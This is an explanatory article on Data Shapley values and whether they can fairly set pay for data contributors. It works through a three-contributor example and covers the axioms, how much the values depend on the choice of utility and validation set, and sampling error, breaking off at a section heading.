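# Paying people for their data: from Shapley values to fair compensation

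## What a Data Shapley value is

Data valuation measures how much a piece of data contributes to a result, usually the accuracy of a machine-learning model trained on it. One of its main methods, Data Shapley, applies a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a joint gain among the people who produced it. In Data Shapley, these are the data contributors, the individuals and organisations whose data go into the model. Each gets a score, and the scores add up to the total improvement from the data. Engineers use such scores to find mislabelled records and to decide what data to collect next. Others hope to use them to set each contributor's pay, which requires much more than the formula.

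### Why people want to pay for data

Most internet users hand over their data in exchange for free services. In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018) objected that companies treat this data as capital they created themselves, which ignores users' role in producing it, weakens users' incentives and spreads the gains unequally. They proposed treating data as labour instead, an idea that goes back to a 2013 book by one of them, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. In a Brookings essay of the same name, the group blames monopsony, a market with so few buyers that they can hold the price down. The group's remedies include competition, a minimum data wage, and data labour unions that could call strikes and vouch for the quality of their members' data.

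Politicians have tended to propose a dividend instead. In February 2019 Governor Gavin Newsom said that Californians should "share in the wealth that is created from their data" (Fortune, 2019). In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to put half the stock of the largest American AI companies into a public fund, because AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity". According to his office's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the first annual payment would be more than $1,000 for everyone in the country. *Texas Senate Nominee James Talarico Puts an “AI Dividend” at the Center* (Knight, 2026) reports that Talarico made a similar pitch, telling a crowd in Arlington that "we want our royalty checks".

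Creators make a narrower claim, based on rights in particular works. NPR's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026) describes a music business that long ran on the principle that anyone who uses a song asks permission and pays. In *Protect creators' rights*, a petition to the UK Parliament, Phelan asked for a law requiring AI developers to disclose the copyrighted works they train on, so that creators can negotiate licences. But licences benefit few people. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) proposes that companies pay a percentage of their EU revenue from AI models into one fund, with most of the money going to creators through collecting societies.

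Pay that follows contribution, as a wage does, requires a measure of what each person contributed, while an equal dividend does not. Two 2019 papers proposed the Shapley value as that measure: *What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019), which introduced the name Data Shapley, and *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019).

### One model and three contributors

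Suppose a company trains a model on data from three contributors, A, B and C. A and B hold near-duplicate data, and C holds something different. A *coalition* is any subset of the contributors, from none of them to all three. The *utility function* assigns each coalition a number for how good a model trained on its data would be. Here the number is accuracy, in percentage points above a baseline with no data. The company measures accuracy on a *validation set*, which is a set of examples it keeps for scoring.

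| Coalition | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 0 | 18 | 18 | 12 | 18 | 36 | 36 | 36 |

B adds nothing to A because B's data repeat A's. C is the weakest alone, but adding it to either A or B doubles the gain. A contributor's *marginal contribution* to a coalition is the change in utility when they join, and it depends on who is already there. A's marginal contribution is 18 points to an empty coalition, 24 to C, and zero to any coalition that includes B.

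The obvious way to score a contributor is to remove their data from the full set, retrain the model, and measure how much its accuracy drops. This drop is the *leave-one-out value*. Without A's data, the company still gets 36 points, so A scores 0. B scores 0 for the same reason. Without C's data, accuracy falls from 36 to 18, so C scores 18.

Another simple rule would pay each contributor for the improvement at the moment of joining. Bax (2019), in *Computing a Data Dividend*, shows what goes wrong with a jigsaw that is worth something only when complete. Whoever places the last piece takes the entire reward, so nobody wants to start and everybody hides a piece. Shapley's solution was to run through every order in which the participants could have joined, and to average. With three contributors there are six orders:

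| Joining order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| A, C, B | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| C, A, B | 24 | 0 | 12 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 24 | 12 |
| Sum | 60 | 60 | 96 |
| **Shapley value** (sum ÷ 6) | **10** | **10** | **16** |
| Leave-one-out value | 0 | 0 | 18 |

The two bottom rows disagree about A and B because each is dispensable only while the other stays. Removing both would lower accuracy by 24 points, yet their leave-one-out values add up to zero, and half of the 36 points is assigned to no one. In Stanford HAI's *Quantifying the Value of Data* (2021), James Zou, co-inventor of Data Shapley, says that leave-one-out misses the interactions between pieces of data. The Shapley value captures them because it also counts what A adds in the orders where A arrives before B.

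Leave-one-out is still useful when a company already holds the data of A and C and is deciding whether to buy B's. B's leave-one-out value is zero, which is the right answer in that case. But for dividing up what all three have already produced, zero for both A and B looks indefensible, because the company could tell each of them in turn that it does not need their data.

### The formula

For any number of contributors *N*, the formula that Jia and colleagues give for the Shapley value of contributor *i* rearranges to

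$$s_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \binom{N-1}{k}^{-1} \sum_{|S| = k,\; i \notin S} \bigl( U(S \cup \{i\}) - U(S) \bigr)$$

where *U* is the utility function, *S* runs over every coalition that lacks *i*, and *k* is the number of members in *S*. The difference in the last bracket is the marginal contribution of *i* to *S*. The binomial coefficient counts the coalitions of size *k* that lack *i*, so the formula amounts to two rounds of averaging: first over all coalitions of the same size, then over the *N* possible sizes. For C the averages are 12 points (joining nobody), 18 (joining one contributor) and 18 (joining two), and their mean is 16. For A they are 18, 12 and 0, with a mean of 10.

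Leave-one-out uses the same marginal contributions as Data Shapley but puts all the weight on the largest coalition, the one that lacks only *i*. Both are *semivalues*, the game-theory term for values that weight marginal contributions by coalition size alone.

Paraschiv and Laoutaris (2019), in *Valuating User Data in a Human-Centric Data Economy*, give an even smaller example. One user's film ratings allow a streaming service to make 12 useful recommendations, another's allow 15, and the two together allow 28. The Shapley values are 12.5 and 15.5, because the users split evenly the one extra recommendation that comes from combining their data. An exact calculation needs a utility for every coalition, which means training seven models for three contributors and more than a million for twenty. In practice, valuers therefore estimate Shapley values from a sample of coalitions.

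### Four axioms, read as rules about pay

The case for the formula rests on a theorem, which shows that the Shapley value is the only way of dividing the total that satisfies four requirements, or axioms. Each axiom has a plain meaning for pay.

- **Null player.** A contributor whose data change the utility of no coalition gets nothing. Merely taking part earns no money. A and B are not null players, whatever their leave-one-out values, because each adds 18 points when joining first.
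- **Symmetry.** Two contributors who make the same difference to every coalition get the same pay. Fame, size and bargaining power count for nothing. A and B must therefore receive equal amounts.
- **Additivity.** If a company uses the data for two purposes and adds up the utilities, each contributor's value is the sum of the values for the separate purposes. Pay does not depend on whether the company keeps one account or two.
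- **Efficiency.** The values add up to the utility of the full data set above that of no data. The company divides all of the gain and keeps no remainder. Jia and colleagues call this property group rationality.

Without efficiency, the other three axioms don't determine the Shapley formula, because leave-one-out satisfies them too. Leave-one-out violates efficiency, since it distributes only 18 of the 36 points in the example. Ghorbani and Zou omit efficiency and state, incorrectly, that the other three axioms determine the formula up to a constant multiplier.

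Jia and colleagues proved that scaling leave-one-out scores up to match the total breaks additivity except in special cases. Suppose the company has a second product, worth 6 points on the same scale, for which only A's data matter. If the company keeps separate accounts, scaled leave-one-out gives C all 36 points for the first product and A all 6 for the second. If it combines the accounts, the raw scores for A, B and C are 6, 0 and 18, the total is 42, and scaling gives A 10.5 and C 31.5. The change in bookkeeping alone moves 4.5 points from C to A. The Shapley values are 16, 10 and 16 under either arrangement.

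The theorem shows that people who accept all four axioms must accept the Shapley split. This is narrower than Zou's claim to Stanford HAI that there is only one way to split a bonus so that "everyone is happy and no one complains". A contributor who thinks that effort, need or lost privacy should count has no reason to accept the axioms, and rejecting them would not be a mathematical error.

### Who counts as a player

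The axioms don't specify who the players are, and the shares depend heavily on that. *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2019) compares a game among data contributors alone with a "composite game" that also includes the analyst who trains the model. In the composite game, data are worth nothing until the analyst joins. In tests on images of dogs and fish, the analyst took the greatest share, and the contributors' values were much smaller than in the data-only game, though correlated with them. Adding the analyst as a fourth player to the game with A, B and C also shrinks their shares. The analyst gets 20.5 of the 36 points, C gets 8.5, and A and B get 3.5 each. All four axioms hold in both versions, so a company and its contributors can't use them to settle a disagreement about which version to use.

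Contributors can also form groups. Bax values their data with the Owen value, which averages over the orders in which whole groups could join and then over the orders within each group. If A and B form a data union, their values rise from 10 to 10.5 each and C's falls from 16 to 15. The gain is small here, but it comes from organising alone, since nobody's data have changed.

### What the 2019 papers were for

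Jia and colleagues had payment in mind from the start. They were building a data market with one of the largest hospitals in the United States, where patients submit parts of their medical records and analysts pay to train models on them, and they needed a way to distribute the analysts' money to the patients. They also suggested that the values could help set compensation after a data breach. Earlier work, which they cite, had already applied the idea of paying people by Shapley value to personal data in simple models of networks and recommendation systems. Jia and colleagues made it feasible for machine learning, where every utility requires a trained model.

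They also proved a result about *stable* learning algorithms, meaning those for which removing any one record barely changes the model. For these algorithms, the gap between any two contributors' values goes to zero as the number of contributors grows, so an equal split can serve as an approximation. Using this approximation to set pay needs care, because the average value also shrinks, in proportion to 1/*N*, while the bound on the gap shrinks only in proportion to (log *N*)/*N*. Two very small shares can therefore still differ several times over. In a set of film ratings, Paraschiv and Laoutaris found that some users were worth as much as four times others.

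Early in their paper, Ghorbani and Zou ask how to compensate each of 1,000 patients whose medical histories train a model to predict heart disease. Most of their experiments, however, concern data quality. They deliberately mislabelled part of several training sets and found that the mislabelled items tended to have the lowest values, so someone checking the lowest-valued items first would find them early. They also predicted skin and breast cancer using records from UK Biobank, a large British health database. Removing the highest-valued patients damaged the model most, and recruiting patients similar to them improved it more than recruiting at random.

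Ghorbani and Zou used the same database to value the data of 22 British health centres for predicting colon cancer, and the Nottingham centre's value was clearly negative. They suspect that its patients were unusual. Age is the strongest predictor in the general population, but at Nottingham the diagnosed and healthy patients did not differ significantly in age. If payment strictly followed value, the centre would owe money, apparently because of its patients' ages.

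Ghorbani and Zou write that a value holds only for a given learning algorithm, performance measure and set of other training data, and that data that are worthless in one context may be very valuable in another. In the example, if B had never taken part, A's Shapley value would be 21 instead of 10 for the same data. They also say that their framework does not capture everything, including privacy and personal association. Jia and colleagues added noise to half of a set of training images, as a privacy technique would, and the value of those images fell as the noise increased. This suggests that if people were paid according to these values, a patient who asked for stronger privacy protection would earn less.

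Ghorbani and Zou write that they "do not propose that people should be exactly compensated by their value", and consider the method more useful for its quantitative insights. Two years later Zou sounded more hopeful, telling Stanford HAI that the values could "become the basis for compensating data producers and data owners". The two statements are compatible, since a basis for compensation need not be the exact sum, but neither includes a method for turning a value into a payment.

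### From a value to a payment

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Data Markets*, whose co-authors include both Jia and Zou, keep pricing apart from revenue allocation. Pricing settles what buyers pay for data. Revenue allocation settles how sellers share the proceeds, and the Shapley value belongs there. A *valuer*, meaning whoever computes the values and often the company that owes the money, has to make several decisions that the formula leaves open:

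1. What should the value measure? Another task, validation set or measure of performance would give A, B and C different numbers.
2. How precise must an estimate be before anyone pays on it? Sampling error that is harmless in a search for bad labels can move money from one person to another.
3. How large is the *payment pool*, the sum set aside for contributors, and how do points become money? Paraschiv and Laoutaris take the pool as given, at 5% or 10% of revenue for instance, and divide it from there.
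4. Will contributors accept their shares, and will the payments attract good data? A share of 10 points out of 36 may not cover what it costs A to share the data, and a rule that pays for copies may bring in more copies.
5. Do the people concerned think the split is fair? They may not share the axioms.
6. What happens to costs and benefits that fall on people outside the deal, such as a relative whose health a patient's record partly reveals?
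7. Who keeps the records and checks the valuer's work? Stanford HAI raises the difficulty of following one individual's data across many tasks, platforms and companies, and a contributor who cannot trace where the data went has no way to contest the payment.

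## Choosing what the value measures

The values of 10, 10 and 16 come from a table of eight utilities that the company made itself. To compute a utility for each coalition, it had to choose a learning algorithm to train on the coalition's data, a score for the trained model, and a validation set. Once the table is complete, the axioms determine how to divide the 36 points, but they give no reason to prefer this table to another, whose Shapley values would also satisfy them.

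### Algorithms and scores

Ghorbani and Zou tested how much the algorithm matters. They valued the 22 British health centres for predicting each of ten cancers with three common algorithms, then compared the resulting rankings. A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The average correlation was 0.52 between logistic regression and random forests, 0.42 between random forests and nearest neighbours, and 0.32 between nearest neighbours and logistic regression. For one cancer, this last correlation was slightly negative.

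More reassuringly, *CS-Shapley* (2022) reports that values computed with a simple classifier generally transfer to other classifiers, including neural networks. One of its tests removed the data that logistic regression ranked highest and tracked a neural network's performance without them. This helps someone cleaning a data set, who needs only a rough ordering. But a payment scheme needs an amount for each contributor, and with a correlation of about 0.5, one health centre could easily gain at another's expense.

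The choice of score can matter even more. In *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025) valued 100 training examples from each of eight public data sets twice, first using accuracy and then the F1 score, which gives no credit for negative cases that the model labels correctly. They kept the algorithm, the test examples and the sampled joining orders the same. On breast-cancer data the two rankings were nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.95. On credit data the correlation was −0.47, so the examples most valuable for accuracy tended to rank low for F1. Both scores are in common use, and the task doesn't determine which one to choose.

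Tamine and colleagues conclude that changing the algorithm disturbs rankings less than changing the score, but their figures only partly support this. On the four data sets where they tried both algorithms, the rankings from logistic regression and a small neural network had correlations between 0.62 and 0.82. On three of the four, this was lower than the correlation between the rankings from accuracy and F1. Some of the difference is probably random variation between runs. Changing the score has a less predictable effect, from almost no change in the rankings to a partial reversal.

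### Choices that leave the model unchanged

Diehl and Wilson (2025) argue in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* that a company doesn't make all these choices by building its product. The product determines only what the algorithm does with the full data set. Shapley values also need a utility for every smaller data set, and nobody would build a product on most of those. Many different utilities therefore fit the same final product. Diehl and Wilson call a collection of such utilities an *ambiguity set* and study three of these sets.

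An analyst must decide how to score coalitions too small to train on. Suppose the analyst fits an ordinary regression with 100 variables to 1,000 records. The method has no unique solution for coalitions of fewer than 100 records. The analyst could switch to a regularised regression, which works with fewer records, or give these coalitions the score of an untrained model, on the grounds that nobody would act on so little data. Both are reasonable. OpenDataVal, a software package for data valuation, ignores coalitions of fewer than five records by default, whatever the task.

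The scale of the score creates a second ambiguity. Mean squared error and its square root always agree on which of two models is better, so engineers can use either to compare models, but the two measures divide credit differently. If one contributor's data cut the squared error from 100 to 64 and the next contributor's data cut it from 64 to 36, their contributions are 36 and 28. On the square-root scale, the error falls from 10 to 8 to 6, so each contributes 2. Any strictly increasing transformation of a score likewise preserves the ranking of models but can change each contributor's share of the credit.

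The remaining set concerns the relative cost of mistakes in yes-or-no predictions, such as a medical diagnosis. Diehl and Wilson use a score called net benefit,

$$\text{NB} = T - \frac{p}{1-p}\,F$$

where *T* is the true positive rate, *F* is the false positive rate, and *p* sets the exchange rate between them. When *p* is 0.5, a point of *F* cancels a point of *T*. When *p* is 0.6, it cancels one and a half. Few organisations know their exchange rate that precisely.

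Changes of the first two kinds are easy to try on A, B and C:

| How the company scores a coalition | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points of accuracy gained | 10 | 10 | 16 |
| The same, but a single contributor's data count as an untrained model | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| 36 if the gain is at least 30 points, otherwise 0 | 6 | 6 | 24 |

In the second row, the first to join earns nothing and the second earns everything the pair achieves. C gains because either pair that includes C reaches 36 points, while A and B together reach only 18. In the third row, customers will buy the product only if the gain is at least 30 points, so a coalition needs C and at least one of the others. C completes a saleable product in four of the six joining orders, and A and B do so in one order each, so the shares of A, B and C are in the ratio 1:1:4.

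The model trained on everybody's data is the same in all three cases, but C's share of the total rises from 44% to 50% to 67%. An all-or-nothing rule is more abrupt than the strictly increasing transformations that Diehl and Wilson consider, but milder changes, such as squaring every gain, also raise C's share, in this case to 54%.

### How far the payouts moved

Diehl and Wilson measured the effect on five public data sets, three for classification and two for regression, favoring medical and social data. They estimated Shapley values by sampling and changed one choice at a time. They varied the size below which a coalition counts as untrained, up to a tenth of the data set. For regression they compared squared error with its square root, and for classification they tried 100 values of *p* between 0.5 and 0.6.

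To compare data sets of different sizes, they divided each person's value by the average value, so a payout of 1 is average. A person's *range* is their highest payout minus their lowest across all the utilities in the set. In the example the average is 12 points, so C's payouts in the three rows of the table are 1.33, 1.5 and 2. C's range is 0.67, and A's is 0.33.

On the credit data, changing only how small coalitions were treated could move the median person's payout by about 5 times the average payout, and some people's by up to 15 times. In a scheme that paid £20 per person on average, a typical person's payment could therefore differ by about £100 depending on a cut-off that few engineers would think about. One likely reason is that the Shapley value gives every coalition size equal weight. Models usually improve fastest on their first few records, so the smallest coalitions contain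 some of the largest marginal contributions.

These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. Each range is the maximum minus the minimum of sampled estimates, so it includes some sampling error. It also describes the worst case, because a valuer who picks a cut-off without looking at the results would rarely land on one person's best or worst option. Still, some people's gains did not simply cancel out others' losses. When Diehl and Wilson drew 100 random groups, each containing a tenth of the data, the groups' total payouts also changed.

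Rankings shifted too, though every data set contained some points that hardly moved. Diehl and Wilson examined a common data-cleaning rule that drops the lowest-valued tenth of points. Depending on the data set and the choice they varied, between 2% and 5% of all points were kept under one utility and dropped under another, a sizeable fraction given that the rule removes only 10%.

Their experiments leave out other choices, such as how to tune the model or prepare the data. *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards* (2025) argues for documenting such decisions. It found that even the method of filling in missing entries can affect which sex or age groups remain after data is removed based on its value.

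### How a valuer could search for a favourable utility

A company that values outsiders' data may also contribute its own, which gives it a reason to favour one group. *Do Data Valuations Make Good Data Prices?* (2025) shows that contributors can manipulate payments too, for instance by misreporting their costs. The company, however, has the advantage of choosing the rules.

The definition of a semivalue shows what such a valuer would look for. Let *P* be the favoured group and *w<sub>k</sub>* the weight on each coalition of size *k*. The group's total value is then

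$$\sum_{i \in P} s_i = \sum_{S} \bigl( |S \cap P|\, w_{|S|-1} - |P \setminus S|\, w_{|S|} \bigr)\, U(S)$$

Each coalition's utility counts towards the value of its members and against the value of everyone outside it. For C, the favoured group, the utility of C alone adds 4 points, and the utilities of A alone and B alone subtract 3 points each. Together, these three utilities lower C's value by 2 points, so scoring all three coalitions as untrained models raises it from 16 to 18.

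Because the total is a plain sum over coalitions, the search is cheap. Diehl and Wilson give algorithms for several situations:

- If the valuer has a short list of defensible utilities, they compute the values under each one and keep the best for the group.
- If the open question is the cut-off for small coalitions, one round of sampling is enough. The valuer stores the average utilities for each coalition size and recombines them for every possible cut-off, without training any more models.
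- If the valuer may treat each small size differently, the number of combinations grows exponentially. But the sum splits by size, so the valuer can pick the best treatment for each size separately.
- If the question is the cost of mistakes, the group's total changes in a straight line with the exchange rate. The most favourable value is always at one end of the permitted interval, and the valuer needs to check only two.

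Valuers usually have to work from samples. The algorithms then come close to the best available utility with high probability, and the number of extra utility evaluations grows only polynomially with the size of the data set. An honest analyst could have picked any option on the list, so this kind of manipulation is hard to prove.

The payouts would not expose it either. In a proof about data selection, Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, point out that many different utility functions produce identical Shapley values. With three contributors, the calculation turns seven utilities into three values, so A, B and C cannot work back from their shares to the table. They would have to see the table, or at least the rule that produced it.

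### Values that are harder to move

Leave-one-out is less sensitive to some of these choices. It puts no weight on tiny coalitions, so how they are scored doesn't matter. In the example, its values remain 0, 0 and 18 when single contributors count as untrained, so A and B still get nothing. Its ranking also stays the same under any strictly increasing change of the score, because every contributor's value starts from the same full-data score and the order depends only on how badly the model does without each of them. The amounts can still change, and so can the ranking if the company picks a different validation set or exchange rate. As Diehl and Wilson note, leave-one-out requires only one extra model per contributor, so it takes little compute to manipulate, but also little for an honest valuer to check.

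The Banzhaf value is another semivalue, which gives every coalition the same weight. Most of the possible coalitions of 100 contributors have about 50 members, so tiny ones have little effect on the value. Diehl and Wilson found its rankings far more stable than Shapley's when they changed the treatment of small coalitions, but about as unstable under the other two kinds of change. On A, B and C it gives 10.5, 10.5 and 16.5. If single contributors count as untrained, C's share rises only from 44% to 45%, whereas under Shapley it rises to 50%. However, the three values add up to 37.5 in the first case and 49.5 in the second, and the company has only 36 points to divide. It would have to rescale them, and rescaling broke additivity for leave-one-out.

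Tamine and colleagues also found Banzhaf steadier when they switched from accuracy to F1, with a correlation of 0.87 on the credit data. But when they compared accuracy with log-loss, which accounts for how confident each prediction is, Banzhaf's rankings agreed clearly less than Shapley's on four of the eight data sets.

They also offer a way to measure, before relying on the values, how much the ranking depends on the choice of score. Many scores for yes-or-no predictions depend only on how often the model correctly predicts yes and how often it predicts yes at all. A valuer can compute each data point's value for both quantities and plot the two values as a point on a plane. Each score corresponds approximately to a direction on that plane, and the ranking is the order of the points along that direction. The measure is the average angle the direction can turn before a given number of pairs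 of points swap places in the ranking, divided by the largest possible average, 45 degrees.

For Shapley values on the credit data, the result was 0.084, meaning that a turn of about 4 degrees was enough, on average, to swap 500 of the 4,950 pairs. For Banzhaf values, it was 0.82, or about 37 degrees. The calculation adds almost nothing to the computation needed to train the models. It does not cover some scores, including log-loss, and the valuer can learn from it that the choice of score matters, but not which score to choose.

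### Whose needs the validation set counts

The validation set determines whose predictions have to be good. Accuracy on a mixed set is the weighted average of accuracy on its parts. By the additivity axiom, each contributor's value is therefore the same weighted average of their values on the parts. Suppose that half of the company's validation examples come from cities and half from the countryside. A and B hold data that suit city customers, and C's data suit rural ones:

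| Utility on | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City examples | 30 | 30 | 6 | 30 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Rural examples | 6 | 6 | 18 | 6 | 36 | 36 | 36 |

Averaging the two rows reproduces the original utilities. The Shapley values for A, B and C are 15, 15 and 6 on the city examples and 5, 5 and 26 on the rural ones, and they average 10, 10 and 16. The values would be 13, 13 and 10 if four fifths of the examples came from cities, and 7, 7 and 22 if four fifths were rural. The final model gains 36 points for both kinds of customer, so nobody could tell from its overall accuracy which mix the company had used.

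An experiment by Ghorbani and Zou shows a similar effect on real images. They took a model that classifies faces as male or female and retrained its last layer on photographs in which 21% of the people were women and 5% were black. They scored the model on a different set, designed to represent both sexes and different skin colours equally, and computed each training photograph's value for that score. All the photographs with negative values showed men, and the top 20% by value showed women. When they dropped the negative-value photographs and weighted the rest in proportion to their value, accuracy on 400 held-out faces from the balanced set rose from 84.1% to 91.5%.

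This worked well for improving the model, but using the values to set pay would reward women for being scarce in the training set and give some men negative pay, although there may be nothing wrong with their pictures. Ghorbani and Zou report no matching run with a mostly male test set, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the pattern the balanced test set caused. The additivity of Shapley values suggests that the effect could be large.

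In another experiment, on hospital readmissions, they grouped patients by sex, race and age, and racial minorities received lower values. They don't explain why. This may be because a small group makes up a small part of the validation set, so better predictions for its members barely raise average accuracy. If so, a group can earn more or less for being a minority, depending on whether the validation set gives it extra weight.

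Averaging also means that a single value per contributor hides who benefits from the data. Tian and colleagues observe that two pieces of data can have equal Shapley values even though each helps with a different class or subpopulation.

In a data market, the buyer may supply the validation set. *SecDVA* (2026) describes a design in which the buyer tests a seller's data against the buyer's own benchmark, while the data and the benchmark both stay private until the purchase. This protects both sides from copying, but it also prevents the seller from seeing the examples that determine what the data are worth.

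A valuer can also change the values by making the validation examples less precise, without changing whose examples are included. Shen, Yang and Liu (2026), in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, added random noise to the features of validation examples, as one might do to protect the people they describe. They used a nearest-neighbour model, which classifies each example by the training records most similar to it. The noise pushed the training records' Shapley values towards zero and left fewer of them positive. The shift always went in this direction, both on one synthetic data set and on real credit-card data.

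Their explanation is that noise changes which training records are closest to each validation example. Near the boundary between two classes, positive and negative contributions then start to cancel, which narrows the spread of values. Away from the boundary, the main effect is that fewer records have a positive value. The narrower spread might not matter much for pay, since a company that divides a fixed sum could scale all the values up again. Losing positive values is more serious, because a scheme that pays only for positive values would pay some people nothing.

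Shen and colleagues propose a correction that restores the original spread of the values and the original proportion of positive ones. On six real data sets, it brought the values much closer to the noise-free ones. But the correction takes both targets from the noise-free validation set, so only a valuer who has that set can use it, and that valuer could compute the values from the set directly.

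### How far context is an answer

Ghorbani and Zou call it "reasonable and desirable" that a value depends on the algorithm, the score and the other data. A patient's record might help predict whether people develop heart disease but be much less useful for predicting at what age they do, and its value should reflect the difference. Jia and colleagues likewise want the value to depend only on the utility function.

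This is a good answer when the company's purpose has changed. If most of its customers live in the countryside, C's data are worth more to it. The dependence on other people's data can also be partly avoided. Ghorbani, Kim and Zou (2020), in *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation*, define a record's value as its average Shapley value over many data sets drawn from the same population. This equals the average improvement from adding the record to a random sample of random size. They prove that, for sufficiently stable utilities, similar populations produce similar values. Under such a scheme, A's value would depend on how common data like A's are in the population, and no longer on whether B took part. It would still depend on the chosen algorithm and score.

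The appeal to context fails for choices about small coalitions and the scale of the score. A company has the same task, customers and final model whether it measures squared error or its square root, so nothing in the context could justify paying someone an extra five times the average payout. Diehl and Wilson are right to call the result arbitrary for these choices.

The cost of mistakes and the make-up of the validation set are partly matters of fact and partly matters of judgement. A hospital can estimate what a false alarm costs, and a company can find out who its customers are, so some choices are better than others. But people can reasonably disagree about whether to judge a product by the customers it has or by everyone it ought to serve. The balanced set of faces reflected a judgement that each group should count equally, not the make-up of any particular company's customers.

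Diehl and Wilson see some promise in using estimated revenue as the utility, since in game theory a coalition's utility is the reward it could obtain by itself. If customers bought the product only when it scored above 30 points, their behavior would justify the 1:1:4 split. But the company would also have to estimate what it could have earned from a product it never launched, one built on A's data alone. Because costs and revenues are uncertain, several answers would be defensible.

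A cautious valuer can compute the values under several defensible utilities. If the results agree, the choice of utility hardly matters. If they conflict, Tamine and colleagues conclude that semivalues are not a reliable guide for that data set. Payment then needs a justification from outside the formula, and the obvious candidate is the contributors' consent. If everyone commits to a utility before anybody computes a value, and someone checks that they keep to it, the valuer cannot search for a favourable one. But agreement may be hard to reach once the contributors have some idea of which utility would favour them. Of the three scoring rules in the first table, plain accuracy gains would suit A and B best, and the 30-point threshold would suit C best.

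## Estimating values precisely enough to pay on

Once the contributors have agreed on a utility function, the valuer must compute it for every coalition. With *n* contributors, that means training $2^n - 1$ models, which is seven for A, B and C but more than four million for the 22 British health centres. For the 1,000 heart patients Ghorbani and Zou imagined compensating, the number has 302 digits.

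### Sampling the joining orders

Ghorbani and Zou therefore average over a random sample of joining orders. Their method, Truncated Monte Carlo Shapley, repeats four steps:

1. Put the contributors in a random order.
2. Add their data one contributor at a time, train a model after each addition, and record the change in the score.
3. Once the score is within a set tolerance of the score for the full data set, stop training and record a zero for everyone still to join.
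4. Average each contributor's recorded changes over all the orders so far, and start again unless the averages have settled.

Calculating every contributor's marginal contribution in one order requires training at most *n* models, so 100 orders for the 22 centres require at most 2,200. Stopping an order early saves the most work in large groups, where the last contributors added usually change the result little. It also introduces a slight bias, because it counts those small changes as zero when they rarely are.

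If the valuer never stops early, the changes in any single order add up to the full gain (36 points in the example), and so do the averages. Sampling error therefore does not change the total, but it does move money from one contributor to another.

### What the error does to pay

Over the six possible orders, A's marginal contributions are 18, 18, 0, 0, 24 and 0. Their mean is 10 and their standard deviation is about 10.2. C's contributions are much steadier, always 12 or 18, with a standard deviation of 2.8. Dividing by the square root of the number of sampled orders gives the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value:

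| Random orders | Standard error for A, in points | As a share of A's 10 points | As a share of C's 16 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.02 | 10% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 1.0% | 0.2% |

With three contributors, sampling is unnecessary because training seven models gives the exact values. In a large group, sampling is often the only option, and ten times the precision still requires a hundred times as many sampled orders.

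A's estimate is noisier because A earns something only when B has not joined first. Contributors with near-duplicates will generally have this problem. Whatever A gains by chance comes almost entirely from B, so after 100 orders their estimates would typically differ by one or two points. Their data are worth exactly the same, so a company would struggle to explain the difference to whichever of them got less.

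The valuer can reduce the error without extra computation by replacing half of the random orders with reversals of the other half, so that A joins before B exactly once in each pair. With 50 random orders and their reversals, A's standard error falls from 1.0 to 0.2. The gain depends on how the contributors' data interact, so it won't always be this large.

Some noise remains however many orders are sampled, because training a neural network involves chance. For instance, the order in which the network processes the examples can vary, so the same data produce a slightly different model each time. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, count this instability among the main weaknesses of values that rely on retraining. If a contributor's effect is smaller than the usual difference between two runs, the valuer has to repeat the training many times to detect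 it.

### When the contributors multiply

Small effects are the normal case in a large group. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, keep one contributor's data fixed and add more and more others, drawn at random from a common population. When *k* others have already joined, the newcomer's data make up a fraction of the pool proportional to roughly 1/*k*, and the marginal contribution shrinks at the same rate. Averaging over all coalition sizes gives

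$$s_i \approx \frac{n_i}{\bar n}\; c_i\; \frac{1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{N-1}}{N}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of records that contributor *i* holds, $\bar n$ is the average number, and $c_i$ measures how far *i*'s data differ from the population in ways that affect the utility. The last fraction behaves like (log *N*)/*N*, the same form as the bound that Jia and colleagues had found for the gap between two contributors. When a group grows from 100 to 10,000, a typical value falls about fifty-fold.

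An estimate must therefore become more precise as the group grows to keep the same relative error. Tamine and colleagues prove that sampling achieves this if the number of sampled orders is much larger than $N^2/\log^2 N$, where $N$ is the number of contributors. That threshold is about 470 for 100 contributors and 1.2 million for 10,000, and each order can require training as many models as there are contributors. This is a worst-case guarantee, and sampling did better in simulations with up to 3,500 contributors because most contributors in a random order join a coalition that is already large, where contributions vary little.

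With 10,000 contributors, over half of the sum in the formula's numerator comes from coalitions of 100 or fewer other contributors. Diehl and Wilson showed that a valuer can score small coalitions in several defensible ways, so this problem remains even in a large group. The $c_i$, weighted by the amount of data, average to zero over the population. To this order of approximation, some contributors therefore have positive values and others negative ones, and a strict scheme would charge those with negative values as well as pay those with positive ones.

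These results rest on strong assumptions. The contributors are independent draws from one population, and the utility depends smoothly on the mix of the pooled data but not on its amount, although language models usually improve with more data of the same kind. The simulations calculated utility with a simple formula rather than by training models. The (log *N*)/*N* rate is best read as a guide to how quickly individual values shrink.

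### Values from a single training run
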